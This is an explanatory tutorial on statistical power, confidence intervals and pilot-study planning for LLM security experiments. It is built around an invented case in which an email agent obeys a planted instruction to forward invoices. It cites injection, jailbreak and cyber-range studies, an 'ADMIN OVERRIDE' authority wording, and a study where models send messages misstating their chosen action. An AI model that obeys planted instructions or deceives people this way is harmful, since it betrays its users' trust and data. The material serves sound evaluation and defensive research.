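# Statistical power and pilot studies in planning LLM security experiments

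## What does an LLM security experiment count, and what is statistical power?

In an LLM security experiment, researchers repeatedly attack a large language model, or an agent (a model that can act through tools such as an email account), and count how often the attack works. Statistical power is the probability that the experiment will detect a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. A pilot study is a small preliminary experiment that gives researchers the numbers they need to calculate power before running the main experiment.

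In an invented example, a company has an agent that reads a user's inbox and answers routine messages. An attacker can email that inbox a planted instruction, such as an order to forward recent invoices to an outside address. The company's security team wants to know how often the agent follows such instructions and whether a filter on incoming mail would help. The team builds 20 test situations, each with its own inbox, user task and planted instruction, and runs the agent on each one 5 times without the filter. The agent carries out the planted instruction in 12 of the 100 runs. The team decides that the smallest improvement worth detecting is a drop from 12% to 6%.

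Each of the 20 test situations is a *scenario*, and each attempt at one is a *run*. The *event* is the outcome the team counts, which it has to define in advance. Here, the event is the agent carrying out the planted instruction. The *arms* are the two conditions the team compares, with and without the filter. The *event rate* is the probability that a run produces the event, for a stated model, attack, scoring rule and set of scenarios. The team can't observe that probability directly, and the pilot's 12 in 100 is an estimate of it.

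When the event is a successful attack, the event rate is usually called the *attack success rate*. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agent security, defines it as successful attacks divided by attempts. Published experiments look much like the invented one. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through poisoned tools, also runs each test case five times. It counts an attack as successful only if the malicious code leaves checkable evidence in the test environment, such as a new file or data sent out.

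A rate per run is only one of several quantities a researcher could report. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent running on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Average attack success over five malicious tasks was 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% with 25. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that success rates for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) fell by 12 to 24 percentage points under a stricter count, which required an automated judge to return ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. The team with the email agent has to pick one of these quantities and stay with it, and it chooses the rate per run.

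### Why one run settles little

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that, in theory, the same input then gives the same output.

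In practice, the same input often doesn't produce the same output. Computers round numbers in ways that depend on the order of operations, and *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes how tiny numerical differences can change which token the model picks and then compound over later tokens and turns. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that attributes most of the variation to server load, because providers process requests in batches whose size changes with traffic. Such differences can easily grow when the model runs as an agent, since one changed word can lead to a different tool call and so to a different email on the screen.

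How much output still varies at temperature zero depends on the model. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in roughly 24% of exact repeats for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. Those figures measure differences in wording, which may not change the outcome, since an agent can ignore a planted instruction in many different phrasings. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) measured outcomes by running 60 attack cases three times on one agent. It found the overall success rate relatively stable, but the number of successful attacks was identical across the three runs in only 16 of 30 categories. The number moved by at most one in 27 of the 30, but a category held only two cases on average, so one changed case is half of an average category.

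If one of the email agent's scenarios has an event rate of 12%, a single run has an 88% chance of producing no events, and all five runs together have a 53% chance of producing none (0.88^5). A scenario with no events in the pilot may therefore be just as dangerous as the average one.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce variation between runs, unless zero is the temperature one wants to study. The change alters the model's behaviour and can move the variation from between runs to between questions, where repetition no longer reduces it. If the company's agent works at an ordinary temperature, a scenario with a 12% event rate at that temperature might produce no events in any run at zero, and the team would record a risk of zero.

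### From a count to a test

The *standard error* is how far chance alone typically puts an estimate from the true value. For a yes-or-no outcome, Miller gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of observations. With 12 events in 100 runs, that is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100), or about 3.2 percentage points. A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 5.6% to 18.4%. Over many valid repetitions, 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. This calculation treats the 100 runs as independent, but five runs of one scenario generally aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

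Suppose the team runs a small comparison, 100 runs in each arm, and gets 12 events without the filter and 6 with it. The *null hypothesis* is that the filter changes nothing and both arms have the same event rate. The standard error of the difference combines those of the two arms, √(3.2² + 2.4²), or about 4.0 percentage points, so the difference of 6 points is about 1.5 standard errors from zero. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. The *significance level* is the p-value cut-off that researchers fix before they see data. The p-value here is about 0.14, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

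Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list common mistakes in interpreting statistical results, and two of them apply here. One is to read the p-value of 0.14 as a 14% chance that the filter is useless. The calculation assumes that the filter is useless, so it can't give the probability of that. The other is to take a p-value above 0.05 as proof that there is no effect. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from about −2 to +14 points, which covers both a filter that makes things slightly worse and one that stops practically every attack.

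The team can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a claim that the filter works when it doesn't, which leaves the company relying on protection it doesn't have. At a 5% significance level, about 5 in every 100 experiments on a useless filter would end this way. A *false negative* is a failure to detect that the filter works, which may lead the company to discard useful protection. *Power* is one minus the probability of a false negative, so a study with 80% power, the conventional target, still misses a real effect of the stated size one time in five.

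### What determines power

Suppose the filter truly cuts the event rate from 12% to 6%, and the team again plans 100 runs per arm. The observed difference will scatter around 6 percentage points with a standard error of about 4.0 points. To be significant, it has to exceed roughly 1.96 × 4.0, or 7.9 points, which is about half a standard error above the true difference. Under the normal (bell-shaped) curve, that happens about 32% of the time, so the experiment's power is about 32%.

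This calculation used the number of runs, the event rate in the unfiltered arm, the size of the effect and the significance level. The table below repeats it, changing one input at a time. It uses the same normal approximation, which is rough when there are few events.

| Runs per arm | True event rates | Significance level | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% and 6% | 5% | 32% |
| 400 | 12% and 6% | 5% | 85% |
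| 100 | 12% and 3% | 5% | 69% |
| 100 | 40% and 20% | 5% | 89% |
| 100 | 12% and 6% | 1% | 14% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. A stricter significance level reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The event rate is the input people have the worst intuition for. Halving a 40% rate is much easier to detect than halving a 12% rate, because the gap is 20 points instead of 6. If the gap stays at 6 points, however, a starting rate near 50% lowers the power. For 50% against 44%, the power is only about 13%, because yes-or-no outcomes vary most when the rate is near 50%.

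Sample-size formulas give the number of runs needed for a desired power. If the budget has already fixed the number of runs, one can instead solve for the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true effect that the study would detect with the chosen power. With 100 runs per arm and 80% power, this is about 10 percentage points, a fall from 12% to roughly 2%, so the experiment is too small unless the filter is nearly perfect.

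Researchers who expect very large effects can use few runs. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks that persist in an agent's memory, used 40 runs per condition. The researchers expected defences to work almost completely or hardly at all, and within each model the observed shifts were either at most 2.5 points or at least 97.5. They also report that the design's power to distinguish an event rate of 0% from one of 10% was 0.21. Few experimenters state such a limit explicitly, though it takes only one sentence. The figure can be checked by counting. If one arm has no events in 40 runs, Fisher's exact test (a significance test suited to small counts) needs at least six events in the other arm for a significant result, and with a true rate of 10%, six or more occur only about one time in five. The researchers therefore ask readers to treat null results for intermediate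 reductions with caution.

### How an underpowered study misleads

The more obvious harm is that an experiment can miss a real effect. With 100 runs per arm, about 68 of every 100 such experiments on the email filter would find no significant difference, even though the filter halves the number of successful attacks. A manager who reads that result may well drop the filter.

The other harm is that the experiments that reach significance are the ones that overestimated the effect by chance. Suppose the unfiltered arm again has 12 events. The p-value then drops below 0.05 only if the filtered arm has 4 or fewer, a difference of at least 8 points when the true difference is 6. The team that observed 12 and 6 measured the filter's effect exactly, but its result was not significant.

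Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, measured this exaggeration by simulating clinical trials that compare two averages. Among significant results, the average estimate was 1.13 times the true effect at 80% power, 1.41 times at 50%, 1.78 times at 30% and 2.86 times at 10%. At 30% power, only about 4% of the significant estimates in the right direction were within 25% of the true effect, and about a quarter were more than double it. The email agent experiment compares event rates instead of averages, but the normal approximation gives nearly the same exaggeration. At 32% power, the average reduction among significant results would be roughly 10 percentage points instead of the true 6, so a filter that halves the event rate would appear to nearly eliminate it.

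An effect found by a weak study is not necessarily strong. Noise can also push an estimate over the threshold, and a small study has a lot of noise. Some readers still assume the effect must be strong, which *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* describes as a known fallacy.

### From pilot to main study

The remedy is to set the size of the main study before running it, in four steps. First, the team runs the pilot. Second, it calculates the size of the main study from the pilot's event rate, the smallest effect of interest, the significance level and the desired power. Third, it records the event, the scenarios, the number of runs and the test in a dated plan, and stops adjusting them. Fourth, it runs both arms of the main study, collects new data and applies the chosen test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language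 Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of ten governments' AI measurement bodies, covers most of this approach. It recommends small runs before full ones, power analysis to set the number of test items, separate data for tuning and for reported results, and preregistration (recording the research approach before collecting data). The guidance formally excludes adversarial testing and agents, though it notes that its practices carry over to many agent evaluations.

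A pilot lets researchers check their procedure and estimate the quantities they need for planning. The email team can find out whether the logs record every message the agent sends, whether the inbox resets between runs, and whether the scoring rule distinguishes an agent that forwards the invoices from one that only mentions the request. The team can also estimate the event rate (12%), how much the scenarios differ from one another, and what a run costs.

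Testing a claim belongs in the main study, not the pilot. The email pilot could not test the filter because all 100 of its runs were done without it. If the team had split those runs between the two arms, the test would have had even less power than the 32% above, and any significant effect would probably have been exaggerated. A team that adjusts its attack or scoring rule while watching the pilot also fits them to those particular runs. CAISI separated development from testing. Its staff, with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, developed new attacks on a random subset of user tasks and then measured them on held-out tasks. Attack success on the held-out tasks rose from 11% for the strongest older attack to 81% for the strongest new one, and the attackers could not have tailored the new attack to those tasks because they had not used them in development.

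## How many runs does a comparison of two event rates need?

With 100 runs in each arm, the email team would have only a 32% chance of detecting a filter that halves the event rate from 12% to 6%. To plan the main study, the team instead sets power at 80% and solves for the number of runs, which comes to 354 in each arm, or 708 in total.

### Deriving the formula

Call the event rate without the filter p1, the event rate with it p2, and the number of runs in each arm n. The standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is

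SE = √([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n)

As before, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 × SE to be significant at the 5% level. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 × SE, half of all experiments would fall short of the cut-off, and the power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true difference has to lie further out. In a bell curve, 80% of results lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below the centre, so the true difference has to be 0.84 × SE beyond the cut-off:

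p1 − p2 = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE

Putting in the expression for SE, squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Miller derives a sample-size formula for model evaluations in the same way. He takes a result exactly at the significance threshold and measures its distance from zero and from the assumed true difference.

For the email agent, the bracketed term is 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.162. Dividing it by 0.06² gives 45, and multiplying that by 2.80², about 7.85, gives 353.2, which rounds up to 354.

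The first two numbers in the formula depend on the significance level and power the team chooses. For 90% power instead of 80%, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the team needs 473 runs per arm. If the team wanted to test ten filters, it could divide the 5% significance level by ten to keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5% (the Bonferroni correction). Each comparison would then need about 600 runs per arm at 80% power.

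The figure of 354 is also slightly low. It relies on the normal approximation, and a team that plans to use Fisher's exact test, which is stricter, needs about 390. It also assumes that the runs are independent, which they would not be if the team ran the same 20 scenarios 18 times each.

### Why rare events cost more

The table shows how many runs per arm it takes to detect a halving from different starting rates.

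| Event rate without the filter | Event rate with the filter | Runs per arm | Expected events without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 55 | 28 |
| 20% | 10% | 197 | 39 |
| 12% | 6% | 354 | 42 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 903 | 45 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,670 | 47 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 47,000 | 47 |

When p2 is half of p1, the formula simplifies to n = 7.85 × (6/p1 − 5). At low rates the 5 hardly matters, so n is close to 47/p1, and an event that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many runs. The last column shows why. When nearly every run has no event, those runs carry little information, so the study needs about 47 events in the unfiltered arm, however many runs that takes.

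The cost of these runs depends on the task. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) ran 460 short agent trials for under $0.36 in total. At that price, the roughly 94,000 runs in the bottom row would cost less than $75, and writing enough different scenarios would be the harder problem. For an agent that works for hours on each attempt, even the number of runs in the top row may be too expensive.

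### What a fixed budget can detect

Suppose the company will pay for 200 runs per arm and no more. The team can then turn the formula around to get the minimum detectable effect:

p1 − p2 = 2.80 × √([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n)

The unknown p2 appears on both sides of the equation, so the team guesses a value, calculates the difference, uses it to improve the guess and repeats. With p1 at 12% and n at 200, the difference converges to 7.6 percentage points, a fall from 12% to 4.4%. The filter would have to stop nearly two-thirds of successful attacks for the study to have 80% power. If it stopped only half, the power would be 56%.

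Doubling the number of runs per arm from 500 to 1,000 lowers the minimum detectable effect only from 5.2 to 3.8 percentage points. With fewer than roughly 60 runs per arm, the study would have a more than one-in-five chance of missing even a filter that stopped every attack.

The minimum detectable effect depends on the budget, while the smallest effect of interest depends on the decision the company has to make. The team said a 6-point drop would matter, so a study that can reliably detect only drops of 7.6 points or more is too small. It would be a mistake to run it anyway and claim that 7.6 points had always been the smallest effect of interest.

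### Standardized effect sizes

Researchers who don't know the event rates in advance sometimes plan with a standardized effect instead. For two proportions, the usual one is *Cohen's h*:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p1) − 2 × arcsin(√p2)

The arcsine transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where yes-or-no outcomes vary least. After the transformation, the standard error is about 1/√n regardless of the rate, so the sample size depends only on h: n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / h². For a fall from 12% to 6%, h is 0.21 and the formula gives 348 runs per arm, close to the 354 from the other formula.

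In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) used a power calculation to plan a preregistered study. They had 18 models play two-player games in which a model chose an action and sent the other player a message. The event was a message that stated a different action from the one chosen. They had no strong expectation about effect size, so they planned for a small-to-medium effect of 0.3 with 80% power. The calculation gave 138 trials per condition, and they ran 144 so that each of 48 prompt orderings appeared three times.

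The figure of 138 trials assumes a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction and so uses a critical value of 1.64 instead of 1.96. A two-sided test would need 175. The tests they report are one-sided, so the analysis matches the plan. But they also corrected for comparing one game with two others, and under their correction the smaller of the two p-values must be below 2.5%. A one-sided test at 2.5% has a critical value of 1.96, so 80% power at that step would also have taken 175 trials.

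The same value of h represents different gaps at different starting rates. An h of 0.3 is a drop from 50% to 35%, from 12% to 4%, or from 5% to 0.6%. If the starting rate is below 2.2%, even eliminating the event entirely gives an h of less than 0.3. The highest deception rate in Taylor and Bergen's main game was roughly 50%, and other models deceived far less often, so their single sample size gave 80% power to detect quite different gaps in different models. That was a reasonable way to plan without prior data. The email team has a pilot and knows which drop would change its decision, so it doesn't need h.

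### Giving both arms the same scenarios

So far the two arms have been separate sets of runs. In a *paired design*, the team runs each scenario once without the filter and once with it, then compares the two outcomes. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and pairing stops those differences from adding noise to the comparison.

Suppose the agent follows the planted instruction two-thirds of the time in 18% of scenarios and never in the rest, which gives an event rate of 12%. The filter halves the rate in each vulnerable scenario. Pairs of runs would then come out as follows:

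| | Event with the filter | No event with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Event without the filter** | 4% | 8% |
| **No event without the filter** | 2% | 86% |

In 90% of pairs, the two runs end the same way. Those pairs count equally towards both event rates and cancel out of the difference. The 6-point difference comes from the *discordant* pairs, in which only one run produced the event. These are 8% of pairs in one direction and 2% in the other. *McNemar's test* uses only the discordant pairs and checks whether they split more unevenly than expected from fair coin tosses.

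Write b for the share of pairs with an event only in the unfiltered run, and c for the share with an event only in the filtered run. The number of pairs needed is

n = [1.96 × √(b + c) + 0.84 × √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

With b at 8% and c at 2%, this gives 216 pairs, or 432 runs instead of 708. Only about 22 of those pairs would be discordant, so the conclusion would depend on just those scenarios.

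How much pairing reduces the number of runs depends on how strongly the scenarios differ. If the filter never let through an attack that had failed without it, c would be zero and 129 pairs would be enough. If the outcomes in the two arms were unrelated, the team would need 359 pairs and would gain nothing from pairing. The email pilot had no filtered arm, so it gives only a rough idea of where the required number falls in this range, based on whether the 12 events were concentrated in a few scenarios. The formula also assumes independent pairs, so the 216 pairs should come from different scenarios.

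In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of the same job, loan or university application that differed in one attribute, and compared the paired decisions with McNemar's test. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 6.0 percentage points more often for the minority-ethnicity version, across 1,490 applications. They report a 95% interval of 2.7 to 9.3 points, calculated with a method for independent groups, which implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. Their p-value from McNemar's test, about 3 in 10 trillion, implies a standard error of only about 0.8 points. Without the pairing, they would have needed about four times as many applications for the same precision.

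They needed that precision because they tested between 30 and 190 attributes per model and corrected for the number of tests. If 20% of pairs are discordant, the smallest difference detectable with 1,600 pairs is 3.1 points at the 5% level. At the 0.1% level, which is closer to the threshold they had to use, it is 4.6 points.

Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, applied the same approach to attacks that pair a harmful request with an image. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models and changed only the image. With 80% power, the minimum detectable effect was 6 to 10 percentage points. It varied by model and comparison because the proportion of discordant pairs varied. By the formula above, 6 points corresponds to about 15% of pairs being discordant, and 10 points to about 40%.

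When Chen and colleagues replaced the images made for each request with images made for other requests, attack success fell by 12 points on Qwen3-VL-8B, which was clearly significant, and by 6 points on Gemma-3-4B, which was not. The minimum detectable effect in similar comparisons on Gemma was 8.5 to 10 points, so the test could easily have missed a real effect of 6 points. Chen and colleagues estimate that a replication would need 830 paired requests to detect an effect of that size with 80% power. They repeated the Qwen comparison on a second benchmark with only 119 requests, where the minimum detectable effect was 13 points. Attack success fell by 6 points there, which they rightly describe as agreement in direction and not as a confirmed replication.

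### Three successes in ten against six in ten

The same arithmetic applies when the event is a model completing a whole cyberattack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reported a significant improvement on such multi-step attacks for a new Anthropic model. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

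The difference between the checkpoints is far from significant (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37), so it doesn't show that the newer one is twice as good at this range. The older checkpoint completed 3 of its 10 attempts, so the newer one would have needed 9 of 10 for a significant difference. The counts don't show that the checkpoints are equal either, because a rough 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 72.

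Detecting a rise from 30% to 60% with 80% power takes 40 attempts per checkpoint by the formula and nearly 50 with Fisher's test. That is a lot of attempts at a 32-step attack, and an evaluator may reasonably spend the money elsewhere.

Some claims don't need a comparison of rates. AISI also reports that the newer checkpoint completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no model had completed it before. One genuine completion is enough to show that a model can complete the range.

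### Power calculated after the result

Rashidi tested whether the wording of a planted instruction affects how often an agent running on GPT-4o-mini obeys it, running each wording once in each of 20 scenarios. Instructions that claimed authority, with phrases such as "ADMIN OVERRIDE", succeeded in 12 of 20 runs (60%), and plainly worded ones succeeded in 5 of 20 (25%). Fisher's exact test gave p = 0.054, just short of significance. Rashidi then used the observed rates in the two-proportion formula to calculate that 28 runs per condition were needed, and estimated that the study had about 67% power to detect the gap.

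Power calculated from the observed effect is only the p-value in another form, though researchers often use it to explain why a result narrowly missed significance. Suppose the observed difference is z standard errors from zero. The p-value depends only on z, and so does the calculated power, which is the chance that a draw from a normal distribution with mean z and standard deviation 1 exceeds 1.96. A p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to 50% power, 0.10 to about 38%, and 0.37 to about 14%. Every non-significant result therefore has calculated power below 50%, whether or not the study was well designed, so this calculation can't show that the study was underpowered.

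By this rule, a p-value of 0.054 should correspond to power of about 49%, not 67%. The figures differ because the p-value comes from Fisher's test, while the 67% comes from a formula that uses the normal approximation. Under that approximation, the same counts give a p-value of about 0.02, which would have been significant. Fisher's test is more conservative with small samples and would need roughly 35 runs per condition for 80% power, instead of 28.

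The 32% power calculated for the email team's 100 runs per arm is different, because the team chose the 6-point drop for its practical importance, not because it had observed one. The minimum detectable effects from Chen and colleagues are also informative, even though the researchers calculated them after collecting the data. They used the number of discordant pairs in the data to measure the noise and did not assume that the observed effect was the true one.

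After a study is finished, a confidence interval is more useful than a power figure. For Rashidi's counts, one standard method gives an interval of about 4 to 58 percentage points for the difference. The wording may therefore have a very large effect or almost none, and neither 0.054 nor 67% shows that range.

Rashidi could also have got more from the same 40 runs by comparing the two wordings scenario by scenario. Both were tested on the same 20 scenarios, but Fisher's test treats them as separate groups. The authority wording succeeded in 12 scenarios and the plain one in 5. If the plain wording never succeeded where the authority wording failed, an exact version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.016. With one such scenario it gives 0.039, and with two it gives 0.065. The number of such scenarios can't be worked out from the totals, so the paired results are needed to tell whether the difference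 was significant.

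## How precisely does a pilot estimate the event rate?

The plan for 354 runs per arm assumes that the agent's event rate without the filter is 12%. That figure comes from 100 pilot runs, and another 100 could easily have produced 8 events or 17. The team therefore needs a range of plausible rates and the number of runs required at each.

The calculations below treat the 100 runs as independent, although they came from only 20 scenarios. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that when 100 maths problems were variants of 10 templates, 95% intervals calculated as if the problems were independent contained the true score only about half the time.

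### Intervals for a small count

The textbook normal-approximation interval for the pilot was 5.6% to 18.4%. This method calculates the standard error from the observed rate. If a pilot happens to produce too few events, the standard error is also too small, so the interval is both too low and too narrow.

Suppose the true rate is 5% and the team does 100 runs. About 12% of such pilots would have two events or fewer, and the textbook interval for two events ends at 4.7%, below the true rate. The interval would contain the true rate in only 88% of pilots, and nearly all the other intervals would be too low.

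Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulation to measure how often normal intervals contain the true rate. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 evaluations at each rate for each of several sizes. With 100 items, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. This average includes rates near 50%, where the approximation works well, so a team studying rarer events should expect the interval to miss the true rate more often. They found similar failures with the bootstrap, which builds an interval by repeatedly resampling the observed data. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

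The normal interval can also include impossible values. For one event in 20 runs, it extends from −4.6% to 14.6%. By a formula from Bowyer and colleagues, the lower end falls below zero whenever a pilot has one to three events in 14 or more runs. With no events, the interval has zero width.

The *Wilson interval* avoids this by calculating the standard error separately for each possible true rate. A rate belongs in the interval if the observed 12% lies within 1.96 of that rate's own standard errors. At a true rate of 7.0%, the standard error is 2.55 percentage points, so 12% is just 1.96 standard errors above it. At 19.8%, the standard error is 3.99 points, and 12% is 1.96 standard errors below. The Wilson interval for the pilot is therefore 7.0% to 19.8%. In general, with p for the observed rate, n for the number of runs and z for 1.96, its two ends are

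[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

In the example with a true rate of 5%, the Wilson interval would contain the true rate in 97% of pilots.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. Its lower end, 6.4%, is the rate at which 12 or more events would occur in 2.5% of pilots. Its upper end, 20.0%, is the rate at which 12 or fewer would occur in 2.5% of pilots. This interval guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, but it's usually wider than necessary, which is why Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval. A team that has to defend an upper limit on risk may still want the guarantee.

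A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each rate was before the pilot. A flat prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After 12 events and 88 non-events, the updated distribution, called the *posterior*, is Beta(13, 89), where each number is one more than the corresponding count. Its middle 95% runs from 7.0% to 19.8%. Given the prior, the team can say there is a 95% probability that the event rate lies in that range, which it couldn't say of a confidence interval.

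| Method | 12 events in 100 runs | 1 event in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.6% to 18.4% | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Wilson | 7.0% to 19.8% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 6.4% to 20.0% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| Beta posterior, flat prior | 7.0% to 19.8% | 1.2% to 23.8% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the Beta posterior, and standard software calculates both. For the email pilot, the two methods give the same results to the first decimal place. Even with 100 runs, using the normal interval instead would change the plan. To detect a halving of the lowest plausible rate, the team would need about 800 runs per arm using the normal interval and 634 using Wilson.

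### From the interval to the number of runs

The team described its smallest effect of interest as a drop from 12% to 6%, which is both a halving and a fall of 6 percentage points. If the true starting rate isn't 12%, a halving and a 6-point fall are different effects and lead to very different plans. The table gives the sample sizes from the earlier formula at the pilot's estimate and at both ends of the Wilson interval, along with the power the study would have if the team kept to 354 runs per arm.

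| True rate without the filter | Runs per arm to detect a halving | Power for a halving with 354 runs | Runs per arm to detect a 6-point drop | Power for a 6-point drop with 354 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0% | 634 | 55% | 164 | 98% |
| 12.0% | 354 | 80% | 354 | 80% |
| 19.8% | 199 | 96% | 606 | 57% |

Detecting a halving takes more runs at the low end of the interval, because half of 7% is a gap of only 3.5 percentage points, but detecting a fixed drop of 6 points takes more runs at the high end, because outcomes vary more at rates closer to 50%. A team that always planned for the lowest plausible rate to be safe would run 164 per arm to detect a 6-point drop, which would be far too few if the true rate were 12% or more.

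*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) lists basing a power calculation on a relative difference instead of an absolute one as a common pitfall. The sample size needed to detect a halving can't be calculated without the starting rate. But a relative target can still be right for some decisions. If the agent receives 1,000 malicious emails a month, a 6-point drop prevents 60 successful attacks whatever the starting rate, while a halving from 7% prevents 35. A company weighing the filter's cost against the damage from attacks would probably care about the number prevented. The proportion stopped might matter more to a company choosing a filter for several agents with different event rates.

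If the team can't settle on one description, 634 runs per arm would give at least 80% power for either effect at any starting rate in the Wilson interval. That is nearly 80% more runs than originally planned.

For a less extreme calculation, the team can draw many possible event rates from the Beta posterior and calculate the power at each one. With 354 runs per arm, the power to detect a halving averages about 80%, but it is below 70% in roughly one draw in six. If that risk is too high, the team can add runs until it's acceptable. The team could also plan for a rate that it is about 80% confident the true rate exceeds. A one-sided Wilson calculation puts that rate at 9.5%, and detecting a halving from 9.5% takes about 460 runs per arm.

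### Rates in both arms

The email pilot had no filtered arm, so the filtered rate in the plan comes entirely from the smallest effect of interest. A few pilot runs with the filter could still show whether it slows the agent or causes runs to fail, but they wouldn't give a reliable estimate of how well it works. Naqvi and colleagues advise using pilots to estimate variability and dropout, not the size of the effect.

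The pilot in *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much rates from a handful of runs can differ from those in the main study. The researchers tested an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash that had to find a generated value in a simulated network and use it later. In the pilot, the agent found the value in 2 of 5 runs with no extra message and in 4 of 5 with a placebo, a message containing no useful information. In the main study, the order reversed, with rates of 72.9% without a message and 64.7% with the placebo. The Wilson intervals for the pilot rates are 12% to 77% without a message and 38% to 96% with the placebo, and each main-study rate falls inside the interval for its condition.

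A pilot can also show that an arm isn't worth running. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) dropped one agent under a preregistered rule after 120 pilot episodes in which that agent produced none of the failures being studied.

### Lost runs

Some runs end without a usable result because the software crashes, a model provider's server times out or the output can't be scored. A pilot should count these separately from runs in which the event didn't occur. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) describes a pilot write-up that reported a hacking agent contacting an off-limits test machine in 0 of 15 runs. One of those runs had no instrument to record such contact, so the correct count was 0 of 14, with one run unmeasured.

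Suppose the email team had to launch 125 runs to get its 100 usable ones, a loss of 20%. To get 354 usable runs per arm, it would have to launch 354 / 0.8, or 443 per arm and 886 in total. Adding 20% to 354 would give 425 runs per arm, of which only 340 would be usable. The loss rate is itself an estimate, with a Wilson interval of 14% to 28%, and at the upper end the team would need to launch 491 runs per arm.

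Lost runs reduce the sample more in a paired design, because losing either run makes the pair unusable. If each run independently had a 20% chance of being lost, only 64% of pairs would survive, so obtaining the 216 pairs in the earlier example would require launching 338.

Launching extra runs makes up the number lost, but it doesn't remove bias if runs that would have produced the event are more likely to be lost. The rate across all 125 pilot runs would be 9.6% if none of the 25 lost runs would have produced an event, and 29.6% if all of them would have. That range is wider than the Wilson interval, so fixing the cause of the losses may help more than launching more runs.

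Losses can also differ between arms. In the main study by Shao and colleagues, the same software fault ended 7 of 276 runs. Five were placebo runs, two were runs without a message, and none were runs with a useful hint. The main comparison, between the hint and the placebo, therefore kept 87 of its 92 pairs. The hint's effect was large enough that the p-value would have been below 0.001 even if all five missing pairs had favoured the placebo.

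A team can decide before the pilot how many unusable answers it will tolerate. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of how safety requirements get lost when one agent hands work to another, set such limits in advance. Its pilot would fail if more than 10% of final answers overall, or more than 25% in any arm, were in an unusable format.

### Cost and time

The pilot for *Signed but Not Safe* also measured how fast runs completed. The researchers used that speed to choose among study sizes they had listed in advance, so that the pilot and main study would fit within 20 hours. For the first model, the main study had 144 pairs of runs for its central comparison, enough to detect a difference of about 12 percentage points with 80% power. Two other models had only 72 pairs each, which raises the smallest detectable difference to about 18 points. For one of them, a failed launch had already used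 some of the available time.

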